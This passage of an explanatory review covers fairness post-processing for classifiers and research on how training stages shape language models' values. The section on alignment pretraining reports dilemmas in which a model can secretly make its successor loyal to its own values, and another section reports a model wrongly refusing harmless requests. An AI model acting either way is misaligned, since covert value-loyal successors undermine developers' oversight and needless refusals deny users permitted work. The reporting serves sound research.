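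Hardt and colleagues estimated what these requirements would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. They assumed that lending was profitable wherever more than 82% of people would repay. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Among people who would not default, the single threshold made Black people much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. They see the lost profit partly as an advantage, because the lender can recover some of it by predicting better for the groups it currently predicts badly.

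The thresholds do not depend on why the groups' scores differ. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary cases. In one, the most accurate score combines an applicant's record with a trait that reveals their group, which looks like profiling. In the other, it uses only income, which happens to differ between groups. The scores, outcomes and groups have the same statistics in both cases, so the method makes the same correction, even though this removes profiling in the first case and compensates for a real difference in income in the second.

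### Do more elaborate methods do better?

Hardt and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect such a simple method to work well. If the score is the best possible estimate of each person's chance of repaying, no other way of satisfying equalised odds gives a lower average loss from mistakes. If the score is slightly off, the average loss rises by at most 2√2 × d. Here d is the largest difference, in any group and for either outcome, between the shares of people whom the actual and ideal scores place above the same threshold. With d = 0.01, the rise is at most 0.028 on a scale where the worst mistake counts as a loss of 1.

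Hundreds of later papers nevertheless claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested such claims by training about 11,000 models for 11 evaluation tasks on six datasets. Most of the data came from US Census Bureau surveys, and the tasks included predicting a person's income or whether they had a job. For each task, they combined four ordinary kinds of model with five fairness methods, two that change the data and three that change the training. They trained each of the 20 resulting combinations, including the ordinary models with no fairness method, 50 times with different settings.

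Cruz and Hardt thought earlier comparisons contained two errors. One was to compare methods that allowed different gaps between groups. Researchers usually used post-processing to remove the gap completely, while other methods left some of it and could therefore be more accurate. Cruz and Hardt worked out how to choose thresholds that leave any desired gap, so they could compare methods at the same level of fairness.

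The other error was to compare methods that started from models of different quality. Suppose a model trained with a fairness method is 78% accurate with a gap of 2 percentage points, and an ordinary model is 80% accurate with a gap of 15. Neither is better on both counts. Cruz and Hardt solved this by "unprocessing" the fair model, which means choosing new thresholds for each group that maximize its accuracy, regardless of fairness. If its accuracy rises only to 79%, the ordinary model probably has better scores, and post-processing that model to a gap of 2 points should leave it at least 78% accurate.

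For each task, they took the model that was most accurate after unprocessing and adjusted only its thresholds. At every gap size, this model matched or beat all the others they had trained for the task, within statistical error. Hardt helped invent the method being tested, but the code and detailed results are public. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a compatible result, that in-processing methods perform almost exactly the same when applied to a finished model's predictions instead of during training.

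Fairness methods applied during training may still be useful despite Cruz and Hardt's result. On three of the five census datasets, the model with the best scores was trained with one of these methods. The methods may have improved the scores for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as extra computation, since training with one of them took about ten times as long as training the ordinary model. The study was also limited to methods with usable published code.

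### When the score has lost information

Post-processing can use only the information in the model's score. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs cases where this limit makes post-processing fail completely.

Suppose half of all applicants would repay. Using group alone, a lender can predict repayment with 90% accuracy, and using savings alone, with 80% accuracy. Among repayers, and among defaulters, savings are equally common in both groups. A model trained to make as few mistakes as possible will approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other, because savings never outweigh group as a clue. If the model outputs only "approve" or "refuse", its output reveals nothing but the applicant's group. A correction applied after training can then equalise the error rates only by approving both groups at the same rate, which is no more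 accurate than tossing a coin. Yet a rule that approved applicants with savings and refused the rest would have been 80% accurate and satisfied equalised odds.

The failure disappears if the model outputs a probability. Someone in the favoured group then scores 0.97 with savings and 0.69 without, and someone in the other group scores 0.31 with savings and 0.03 without. Thresholds of 0.8 for the favoured group and 0.2 for the other approve exactly the people with savings. But in Woodworth and colleagues' second example, the correction fails even with probabilities. The model may use only one feature and it uses group membership, so its score doesn't reflect savings. They conclude that developers generally need to consider fairness during training.

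Cruz and Hardt found no sign of such failures in their data. They suggest that modern methods produce nearly ideal scores from tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns like the lender's files. This may not be true of images or text, which their study did not include.

### Images and text

The evidence from images is less favourable to post-processing. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared fairness methods on seven image datasets. Most did not reliably beat an ordinary model with carefully chosen training settings. One method, OxonFair, sets a threshold for each group. It could not handle one dataset with more than two possible answers. On the other six, it brought the groups closer to equalised odds three times and moved them further from it three times.

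| Dataset | Ordinary model | OxonFair | Penalty during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, by age | 86.8 | 99.3 | 98.2 |
| Skin lesions, by skin type | 94.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Birds, by background | 66.5 | 95.0 | 87.5 |
| Celebrities' hair, by gender | 81.9 | 78.1 | 93.9 |
| Gender from faces, by race | 97.6 | 96.4 | 98.1 |
| Visible faces, by gender | 96.5 | 83.4 | 98.9 |

A score of 100 means no gap. The last column shows GapReg, a method that penalises gaps between groups during training. It improved the score on all six datasets but made the model less accurate on all except the bird dataset. These results do not refute Cruz and Hardt, because Tan and colleagues chose between versions of each method by comparing accuracy in each group, not equalised odds. A direct test would set the thresholds for equalised odds and compare the methods at the same gap.

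Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, developed a way to correct classifications by language models whose parameters outsiders cannot see or change. They asked each model, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, how likely each answer was (for example, that a comment was toxic) and how likely the person was to belong to each group. They then trained a small classifier on these probabilities with a fairness requirement, leaving the language model unchanged.

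The approach worked on all five datasets tested. On one, which involved predicting income, the small classifier needed only four numbers per person. With fewer than about 1,000 training examples, it offered a better compromise between accuracy and fairness than classifiers trained on the original data or on the language model's internal activity. With more examples, the other classifiers did better because the four numbers left out useful information. The method requires a fixed list of possible answers, so it cannot be applied directly to a chatbot's free-form replies.

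### Knowing who belongs to which group

A lender cannot apply a separate threshold to group B without knowing who is in it, and the law may not allow the lender to use that information. When nobody has recorded people's groups, a system can guess them. OxonFair does this, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard descriptions of fairness methods. The accuracy of the guesses depends on the material. In Xian and colleagues' experiments, a language model's answers identified a person's sex from a biography about 99.6% of the time, but their race from a criminal record only 66% of the time, and in the second case asking about race did not help.

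Recorded groups can be wrong too. *OxonFair* (2024) warns that outsiders assigned the group labels in its image and text data, so the labels may not match how people see themselves. Some organisations randomise a share of recorded groups to protect people's privacy. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) points out that applying Hardt and colleagues' method unchanged to such records does not guarantee equalised odds for people's true groups, and develops a modified version that does.

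Small groups cause a different problem. If a sample includes two repayers from one group and three from another, the lender can approve the same share of each only by approving all of them or none. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a popular thresholding tool on models in eight evaluations, including criminal justice, lending and education. The tool was supposed to give each group the same share of positive decisions. It narrowed the gap between groups in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 20 percentage points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where the gap had been below 5.

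Most of the failures with large gaps came from how Narla measured the gaps. Narla compared the best- and worst-treated groups however small they were, and the criminal justice test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, 13 of the 14 large gaps narrowed. In the remaining case, the tool had chosen its thresholds on the training data, which the model had almost memorised. Those thresholds widened the gap from 23.5 points to 36.3, while thresholds chosen on separate data narrowed it to 0.7.

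### Smaller gaps with more mistakes

A correction can narrow the gap between groups while making decisions worse for all of them. In Narla's lending data, one model had flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely to default almost three times as often as those in the highest. After the correction, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from less than 4%. The true default rate was 20%. Some of the increase came from a change in how the correction tool weighted false alarms against missed defaults, but Narla did not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the fairness requirement.

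*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from a public college in Ontario. The college buys software that predicts which new students will complete their programmes, so that advisers can contact the others. Because the researchers could not experiment on the purchased system, they trained a similar model on half of 168,550 student records, then used the other half to set up and test six corrections that left the model unchanged.

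Before one correction, the model missed 56% of struggling women and 41% of struggling men. The correction narrowed this gap from 15.5 percentage points to 10.3, but it did so by predicting success for nearly everyone, so the model then missed 84% of struggling women and 73% of struggling men. Another correction equalised the share of students predicted to succeed at about 50%, which would have sent advisers roughly half of all students when they had time for at most a quarter. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases where the measures on an institution's dashboard improve but its students are no better off.

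Someone also has to decide which group needs help. In two of the six corrections, the researchers' programs treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted that they would succeed more often than domestic students. One of these corrections widened the gap from 16 points to almost 21. When the researchers used the model's predictions to identify the disadvantaged group, the same correction narrowed the gap.

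### What counts as a mistake

All these methods measure mistakes against the recorded labels, so a lender that uses post-processing can change who bears its mistakes but not what counts as a mistake.

Suppose the lender with three score bands uses the coin toss, and so approves 30 of group B's 50 repayers. It sees what happens to the people it approves, but has to guess about the rest. If it records only 10 of the 20 repayers it refused as people who would have repaid, its files show 40 repayers in group B. The approval rate for repayers then appears to be 30 out of 40, or 75%, when it is really 60%. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the general formula:

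measured rate = true rate × (real repayers ÷ recorded repayers)

If group A's records are accurate, its rate is correctly measured at 60%. The lender will conclude that it is favouring group B and approve fewer of group B's members, although the two groups' true rates were equal. Blum and Stangl's biased labeller does not cause this error, because it hides repayers at random.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reproduced this effect experimentally in models that mark which parts of a picture belong to an object. As the training labels became more biased, the gap between groups grew from 5.5 to 17.0 percentage points when measured against clean labels, but appeared to shrink from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the biased ones. The paper warns that closing the apparent gap could increase the real one. Defrance and colleagues ran into a similar problem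 with the school data.

Some labels are judgements. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) contrasts "earning over $50,000", which is a fact, with "good risk", which is somebody's opinion of a borrower. If the people who assigned the "good risk" label underrated women, a model that satisfies equalised odds will also approve too few women.

A factual label can still measure the wrong thing, as the hospital algorithm's cost label did. The Ontario college counts a student as unsuccessful whether they failed, ran out of money or transferred to another institution. McConvey and colleagues acknowledge that every fairness measure they report depends on that definition.

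The profit figures for credit scores also depend on how default is defined. Hardt and colleagues counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. By that definition, about 18 in 100 people with a score of 620, a common cut-off for the best loan rates, would default. Only about 2 in 100 would default on a particular new loan. The method can equalise error rates under either definition, but the lender has to choose which one to use.

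## At which stage of training do language models acquire their values?

Somebody chose the label for every example in a lender's training data, so a biased labeller can explain a biased model. When a language model is pretrained, the label for most text is the next token, and nobody has rated the passage as fair, kind or offensive. Models learn from explicit judgements mainly during post-training. If a chatbot leans one way on immigration, its developer may have taught it to, or it may have picked up the lean from trillions of unrated tokens in pretraining.

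Developers usually describe post-training as the stage that teaches values. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* sets out the values its Claude models are meant to have, and the company says the document directly shapes their behaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes a similar division between pretraining and post-training. The team filtered sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining text. It then trained a separate copy of the pretrained model on the principles it should follow, and used that copy as one of two teachers for the final model. The filtering also involved a judgement about what a model should be trained on, though a much cruder one than a rating of each answer.

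### Measuring a model's values

To find out when a model acquires a value, researchers need a measurement they can repeat at each stage of training. Many use surveys written for people. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asked a Claude model 55 questions from the World Values Survey, both directly and as requests for advice. Huang, Durmus and colleagues instead analysed hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude and listed the 3,307 values that its replies stated or demonstrated. Anthropic later used that list to write scenarios in which a model cannot fully satisfy two values at once, and compared the choices of twelve leading models.

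Surveys are the easiest method to use and have attracted the most criticism. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five leading models on 180 questions from international opinion surveys and varied only the format, for example by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its wording. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries when people answer the same questions, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

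Khan and colleagues also re-examined a well-known finding that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original study made the model choose between saving lives in one country and in another. When Khan and colleagues offered four options, each favouring one of the two countries, GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", it chose that option for every pair among 11 countries.

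Khan and colleagues conclude that such rankings are largely a product of how researchers ask. The evidence in this case can also be read another way. A forced choice can turn a very slight preference into a clear ranking, but a neutral option can also hide a real preference, especially if post-training has taught the model to answer that all lives are equal. Khan and colleagues accept that surveys may still work in narrow cases. If two models answer the same questions differently in the same format, the difference must come from the models, even if neither set of answers amounts to a stable opinion.

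Comparing a model's values across training stages is harder than comparing the values of finished models, because a base model may not respond to a question with an answer. A change in its responses after post-training can mean that the model has acquired a value or only that it has started answering.

### What reward models inherit

A reward model's values may come partly from pretraining, as well as from the people whose comparisons trained it. Developers usually start with an existing language model, whose parameters pretraining has already set. They replace or adapt its output so that it gives a score, then train it further on comparisons.

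*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma models. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer, so they didn't have to choose a list of options themselves. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

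They then compared how the models ranked 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual achievement. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. On questions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed, which suggests that the models were not simply giving higher scores to familiar words.

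The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Llama-based models did not rank achievement above relationships overall. Their ten highest-scoring answers included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models' top ten included 5 communion words and no agency words.

A second word list, covering moral concerns, gave less clear results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as answers to "best" and lower as answers to "worst", as expected if the scores reflected a value. But for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the model family that ranked them higher for "best" also ranked them higher for "worst". A model may score "loyalty" highly as both the best and the worst thing only because the word is a plausible answer to either question.

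### Tracing the difference back to the base model

The reward models' developers had used various comparisons and methods, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same difference in the language models that the reward models were built on. They examined the probability that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model each gave to 82 agency and communion nouns. The difference appeared in the post-trained versions and also in the base models, which had not had any post-training.

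They also used a mathematical link between language models and rewards. In a standard form of preference optimisation, the ideal new model gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability

π_new(y|x) ∝ π_old(y|x) × exp(β r(x, y))

where r is the reward and β controls how strongly the reward counts. Rearranging this gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) log[π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

For any two language models, one can calculate the reward that would turn the first into the second, even if the second was not trained from the first.

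The raw ratio is misleading for very rare words. If one model gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a trillion, the ratio is 1,000, although neither model would ever produce the token. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the difference in logarithms by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of p = 0.1 and Llama gives it q = 0.4. The score is 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35, while the meaningless token's score is almost zero. To check the score, the team trained a version of Gemma to favour ten words about authority. The score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried.

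In the actual models, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens, while "Love" was second from the bottom, just above a piece of text formatting. When the comparison was repeated for 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

### How far 100,000 comparisons narrowed the gap

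Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the beginning, narrowed early on, and stopped changing about a third of the way through training. It never fully closed.

Training on more comparisons narrowed the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models, though it took roughly 100,000 to largely remove it. The team tried sets of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from one source and 77,000 from another, and the source made little difference. The same number did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose reward models leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more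 than 630,000 comparisons. That developer's training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

The loss function helps to explain why comparisons can leave such differences in place. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If both answers have the same score, the loss is 0.69. Once the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, the loss is only 0.13, and the pair has little further effect on the parameters. If most pairs compare a good recipe with a bad one, or a working program with a broken one, a reward model can fit them well without much change to how it scores "love" and "freedom".

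The experiment shows that training on identical comparisons can produce reward models with different values. It is weaker evidence that the difference comes from pretraining, because both models had already been through some post-training before they were trained on the comparisons. However, the base models differed in the same direction, which suggests an earlier origin. Llama and Gemma differ in architecture and training methods as well as pretraining text, and the study cannot establish which of these produced the difference.

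### Fine-tuning examples and political stances

Other studies find that post-training has much more influence. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four base models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. They drew 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", from an existing collection of prompts by people in 75 countries, rephrasing prompts as questions where necessary. They collected five answers to each question at regular points in training. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 judgements and agreed with 92%.

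A model's value on a topic was the average of each of those three probabilities, and the drift was the change in each average over a stage of training. If the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose from 0.30 to 0.68, the drift towards neutrality would be 0.38.

They measured that drift when they fine-tuned a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier OpenAI chatbot. Most of it happened in the first 9% of training. When they fine-tuned the same base model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a language model, neutrality rose by only 0.01, while support for immigration rose by 0.15. The models had absorbed the stances in the examples. About 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The pattern was broadly the same for Llama and Qwen. Developers mostly use the two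 datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not political views.

Preference optimisation then changed less. The team used two popular sets of comparisons and three training methods, and reports that the stances remained largely as fine-tuning had left them. But there were some sizeable exceptions. With the SimPO method, support rose by 0.18 on immigration and by 0.27 on climate change, which is more than Alpaca had moved support for immigration.

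Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the comparisons themselves caused the small changes. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. Training a model to prefer the clearer of two neutral answers does not teach it to stop being neutral. To test this, they had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They always labeled the supportive answer as chosen in one version of the data and as rejected in the other.

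These comparisons could move the model a long way, depending on the method. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the model on the pairs themselves without a reward model. When supportive answers were the preferred ones, DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53, while SimPO raised it by 0.15. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, uses a reward model and subtracts a penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model:

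objective = average reward − β × KL(new model, fine-tuned model)

With PPO, support did not change. Reducing the penalty β allowed larger changes. When opposing answers were preferred, even DPO moved the model only partway toward them, so the stance it had after fine-tuning still mattered.

Bhatia and colleagues did not vary pretraining, and they acknowledge that models may acquire some values during pretraining. They also cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues reporting that supervised fine-tuning is the main source of safety behaviour in Google's Gemini models. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of post-training on controlled mixtures of opinions.

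### Did the chat models learn to take sides?

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) make the stronger claim that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. They compared the base and chat versions of seven models from seven developers in the United States, France and China. Each test described an incident between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military plane that the other country flew into its airspace, and the two disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and order, and kept the 31 scenarios in which the answers to the two questions were usually consistent.

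The clearest result came from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its base model was close to even between China and other countries, but its chat version favoured China by 2.91 in log-odds, or odds of about 18 to 1. Alibaba had pretrained the base model largely on Chinese text, so the base model's near-even result counts against the simple theory that Chinese text makes a model pro-China.

The evidence across all seven developers is less definite. Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction their developer's nationality would suggest, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.125). A test that also accounted for the size of the changes was significant (p = 0.032). Of the four Chinese chat models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and one moved away from favouring China.

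Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that their questions may have missed a preference in a base model. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of 0.04%, so its apparent neutrality is very weak evidence that it has no preference. Qwen's base model did answer in the required format, which makes its near-neutral result more convincing. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a study of American party politics, concludes nearly the opposite about a Llama model: alignment training hides partisan structure but leaves it intact.

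Another test suggests how the two stages might combine. Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with invented ones, some with names that sounded Chinese, English, Arabic or Slavic. Qwen's chat version favoured "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least. The post-training data is unlikely to have mentioned Zhaodong, so the model probably relied on associations between sounds and nationalities, most of which it would have learned in pretraining.

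### Changing the pretraining text

A direct way to test how pretraining affects a model's values is to change the pretraining text and train a new model from scratch. This is expensive, so the models in these experiments are small by current standards.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. They had GPT-4 rate 10,000 passages of web text for harmfulness and trained a classifier on those ratings. They then used the classifier to help score the rest of the text from 0 (safest) to 5. Pretraining text can therefore be labeled. The team tried several ways of using the scores.

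All the models then went through the same safety training, after which they almost never complied with harmful requests. The differences emerged after a little more fine-tuning on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
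| The same, plus examples of refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus essays on why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model cannot learn how to respond to such material if it has never encountered it. The rewritten passages kept the facts but explained the harm. For example, a web page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.

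The team reduced the rate to about 8% by also inserting a warning tag into harmful passages during pretraining, then steering the finished model away from text likely to produce the tag. When they introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, the rate stayed at around 30%. The comparison is useful because it tests the same idea at different stages of training.

More refusals are not an improvement if the model also refuses harmless requests. Maini and colleagues tested their models on 300 harmless requests that sounded risky and found no increase in wrongful refusals. But *Beyond Safe Data (2026)* reports that their model refused to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style and to design an advertisement for nappies. That paper's own method adds regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, this method reduced the rate of successful attacks on the base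 model from 9.9% to 2.9%, and a variant reduced it to 1.0%.

### Stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked in *Alignment Pretraining* whether a model's behaviour depends on the text about AI in its training data. Many films, novels and research papers on the web describe AI systems that deceive people or seize power. If a developer trains a model on this text and then tells it that it is an AI assistant, the model might predict that an assistant behaves that way.

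The team pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. One version used ordinary text, and another left out most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents. Two more kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, describing AI systems that behaved badly in one version and well in the other. The team then gave the models dilemmas with two possible actions. In one dilemma, the model is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to its own values.

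| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better test. For each scenario in the middle column, the team had generated nearly 3,000 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and made the right choice, so the improvement there might be little more than memorisation. The scenarios in the last column had no matching documents, and the improvement was just as large.

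All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on ordinary text made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. The effect of pretraining was smaller than before post-training but still large.

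After post-training, the model that had read documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. However, adding similar documents late in pretraining made the final model behave worse.

Adding the good documents late worked nearly as well as including them throughout. A model that saw them only in the last 1% of pretraining made the bad choice 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model that saw ten times as many from the start. This makes the method more practical, but it also makes the stages harder to tell apart, because a short final round of training on carefully chosen documents resembles fine-tuning, even if developers count it as pretraining.

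The evidence has other limits. A model that chooses correctly between two options may not behave well in a long task. The team trained each version only once, which took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so it could not measure how much results vary by chance. The post-training examples also dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous information rather than deception or power-seeking, and better-targeted examples might have closed more of the gap.

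Filtering has a stronger record at removing knowledge than at instilling values. Tice and colleagues cite 2025 work by O'Brien and colleagues, which showed that careful filtering can leave a model ignorant of chosen technical subjects. For example, a model cannot explain how to make a weapon if it has never read about it. But in both sets of pretraining experiments, adding text did more to improve models' choices in dilemmas than removing text did.

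### Comparing released models

Values vary among finished products. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* compared three of the company's models using 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. It grouped the 3,307 values from the earlier study into 339 and looked for those that tended to appear together. This produced four scales, including one from deference to caution and another from warmth to rigour.

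Opus 4.7 was the most cautious model, at 0.24 standard deviations from the average, and Sonnet 4.6 was the most deferential, at 0.14 in the other direction. The difference is real but small. If scores are normally distributed, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same. The four scales together account for 15% of the variation. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that Sonnet 4.6, one of the models studied, also assigned the value labels.

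The same models also varied by language, expressing the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian, after adjustment for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Anthropic suspects uneven training data but does not know which data, or which stage, is responsible.

In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, published in October by the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to models from China, the United States and elsewhere. He counted an answer as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the government favourably by Western liberal standards or sided with state authority. Chinese models sometimes criticised their government sharply, and some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated official claims. Most models were more favourable to China when he asked in Simplified Chinese than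 in English, and the difference was much larger in the Chinese models. Chinese models were generally less pro-China when told that a company in the United States was using them. Requiring a yes-or-no answer changed some results substantially, much as Khan and colleagues would have predicted.

Neither comparison can isolate a cause, because released models differ in many ways. A Chinese developer may use more Chinese text in pretraining, hire Chinese annotators, write different fine-tuning examples and follow Chinese content rules at every stage. Any of these could produce the same lean. Anthropic knows how it trained its models, but it also changed several things from one model to the next. To identify the cause, researchers have to change one stage and keep the others fixed, as Tice and colleagues did with pretraining text.

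### Reconciling the results

The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Christian and colleagues measured how reward models built on two model families rank single words. Bhatia and colleagues measured stances in written answers and started from base models that had never learned to answer questions. A model could become neutral on immigration during fine-tuning and still score "freedom" above "love".

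Tice and colleagues' experiment covered both pretraining and post-training, and both had an effect. For the model pretrained on ordinary text, post-training and the prompt together reduced bad choices from 45% to 34%. Changing the pretraining text as well reduced them to 9%. Pretraining mattered more in this experiment, but the post-training had been aimed at other problems.

A plausible explanation for most of these results is that each stage changes the tendencies its examples relate to and leaves others roughly unchanged. WildChat contains many neutral answers on political topics, so it made models neutral. Ordinary comparisons rarely contrast political stances, so they changed models' stances less. Few comparisons weigh love against freedom, so reward models kept much of what they started with. No study has tested this explanation across all the stages, and it is at best approximate,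 because fine-tuning on mathematics examples undid much of the safety training even though they contained nothing about harmful requests.

All of these experiments concern data at some stage of training, whether web pages, example answers or comparisons. Evidence that post-training sets a value therefore still points to data as the origin, but to a smaller dataset that somebody chose more deliberately.

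### What is left for the parameters to explain

Christian and colleagues trained two models on the same comparisons and got different values, so the new data alone cannot explain the outcome. The difference came from the models' starting parameters. But earlier training had set those parameters, so the question of where the values originated mostly becomes a question about that earlier training.

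Some of the difference may come from the training method rather than the data. Using the same comparisons and changing only the method, Bhatia and colleagues measured a drift of 0.53 with DPO and none with PPO. Architecture and the random starting values of the parameters could also contribute. Measuring their share would require pretraining several models on identical text while varying only those features, which none of these studies did.

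Claude's replies are warmer in Hindi than in Russian, even though its parameters are the same in both cases. The parameters therefore store something closer to a set of tendencies that depend on the context than to a single fixed preference.

For a company that builds on someone else's model, the starting parameters matter more than how they were trained. The company can download Llama or Qwen but usually not the training text, so it inherits any values the model acquired in pretraining. It can then fine-tune the model. Ozerov found that some fine-tuned versions of Qwen lean less towards official Chinese positions than the original, although that lean still appears in some answers.

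## Can values be located and edited inside a model's parameters?

A language model's parameters are unlabelled, unlike the lender's postcode weight, and each one affects many kinds of answer. This makes it hard for a company that downloads a model with an unwanted value to find the parameters responsible and change only those. Researchers therefore usually look for values in the model's activations, the numbers it computes from a text to predict the next token. Unlike the parameters, activations change with every text.

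A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. Each list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in that space is a way of changing all the numbers at once in fixed proportions. Researchers say a direction represents a property, such as rudeness, if vectors lie further along it when the text has more of that property. They measure how far a vector h lies along a direction v of length 1 by computing h·v, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

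### The gender direction in word embeddings

This idea became well known through word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed vector. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied an embedding trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. Subtracting vectors can solve analogies. The difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", but also to that between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". The researchers generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and had ten American crowd workers judge each one. For 29 of the analogies, at least half the workers thought the analogy reflected a gender stereotype.

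To find a gender direction g, they took the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and calculated the one direction that best summarised them. They then removed it from every word that they thought should be neutral:

w_new = (w − (w·g)g) ÷ length of (w − (w·g)g)

Suppose an embedding has only three numbers per word and the first records gender. If "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), removing the gender part leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and restoring the length to 1 gives (0, 1, 0). Words that have a gender by definition, such as "mother", keep their gender part.

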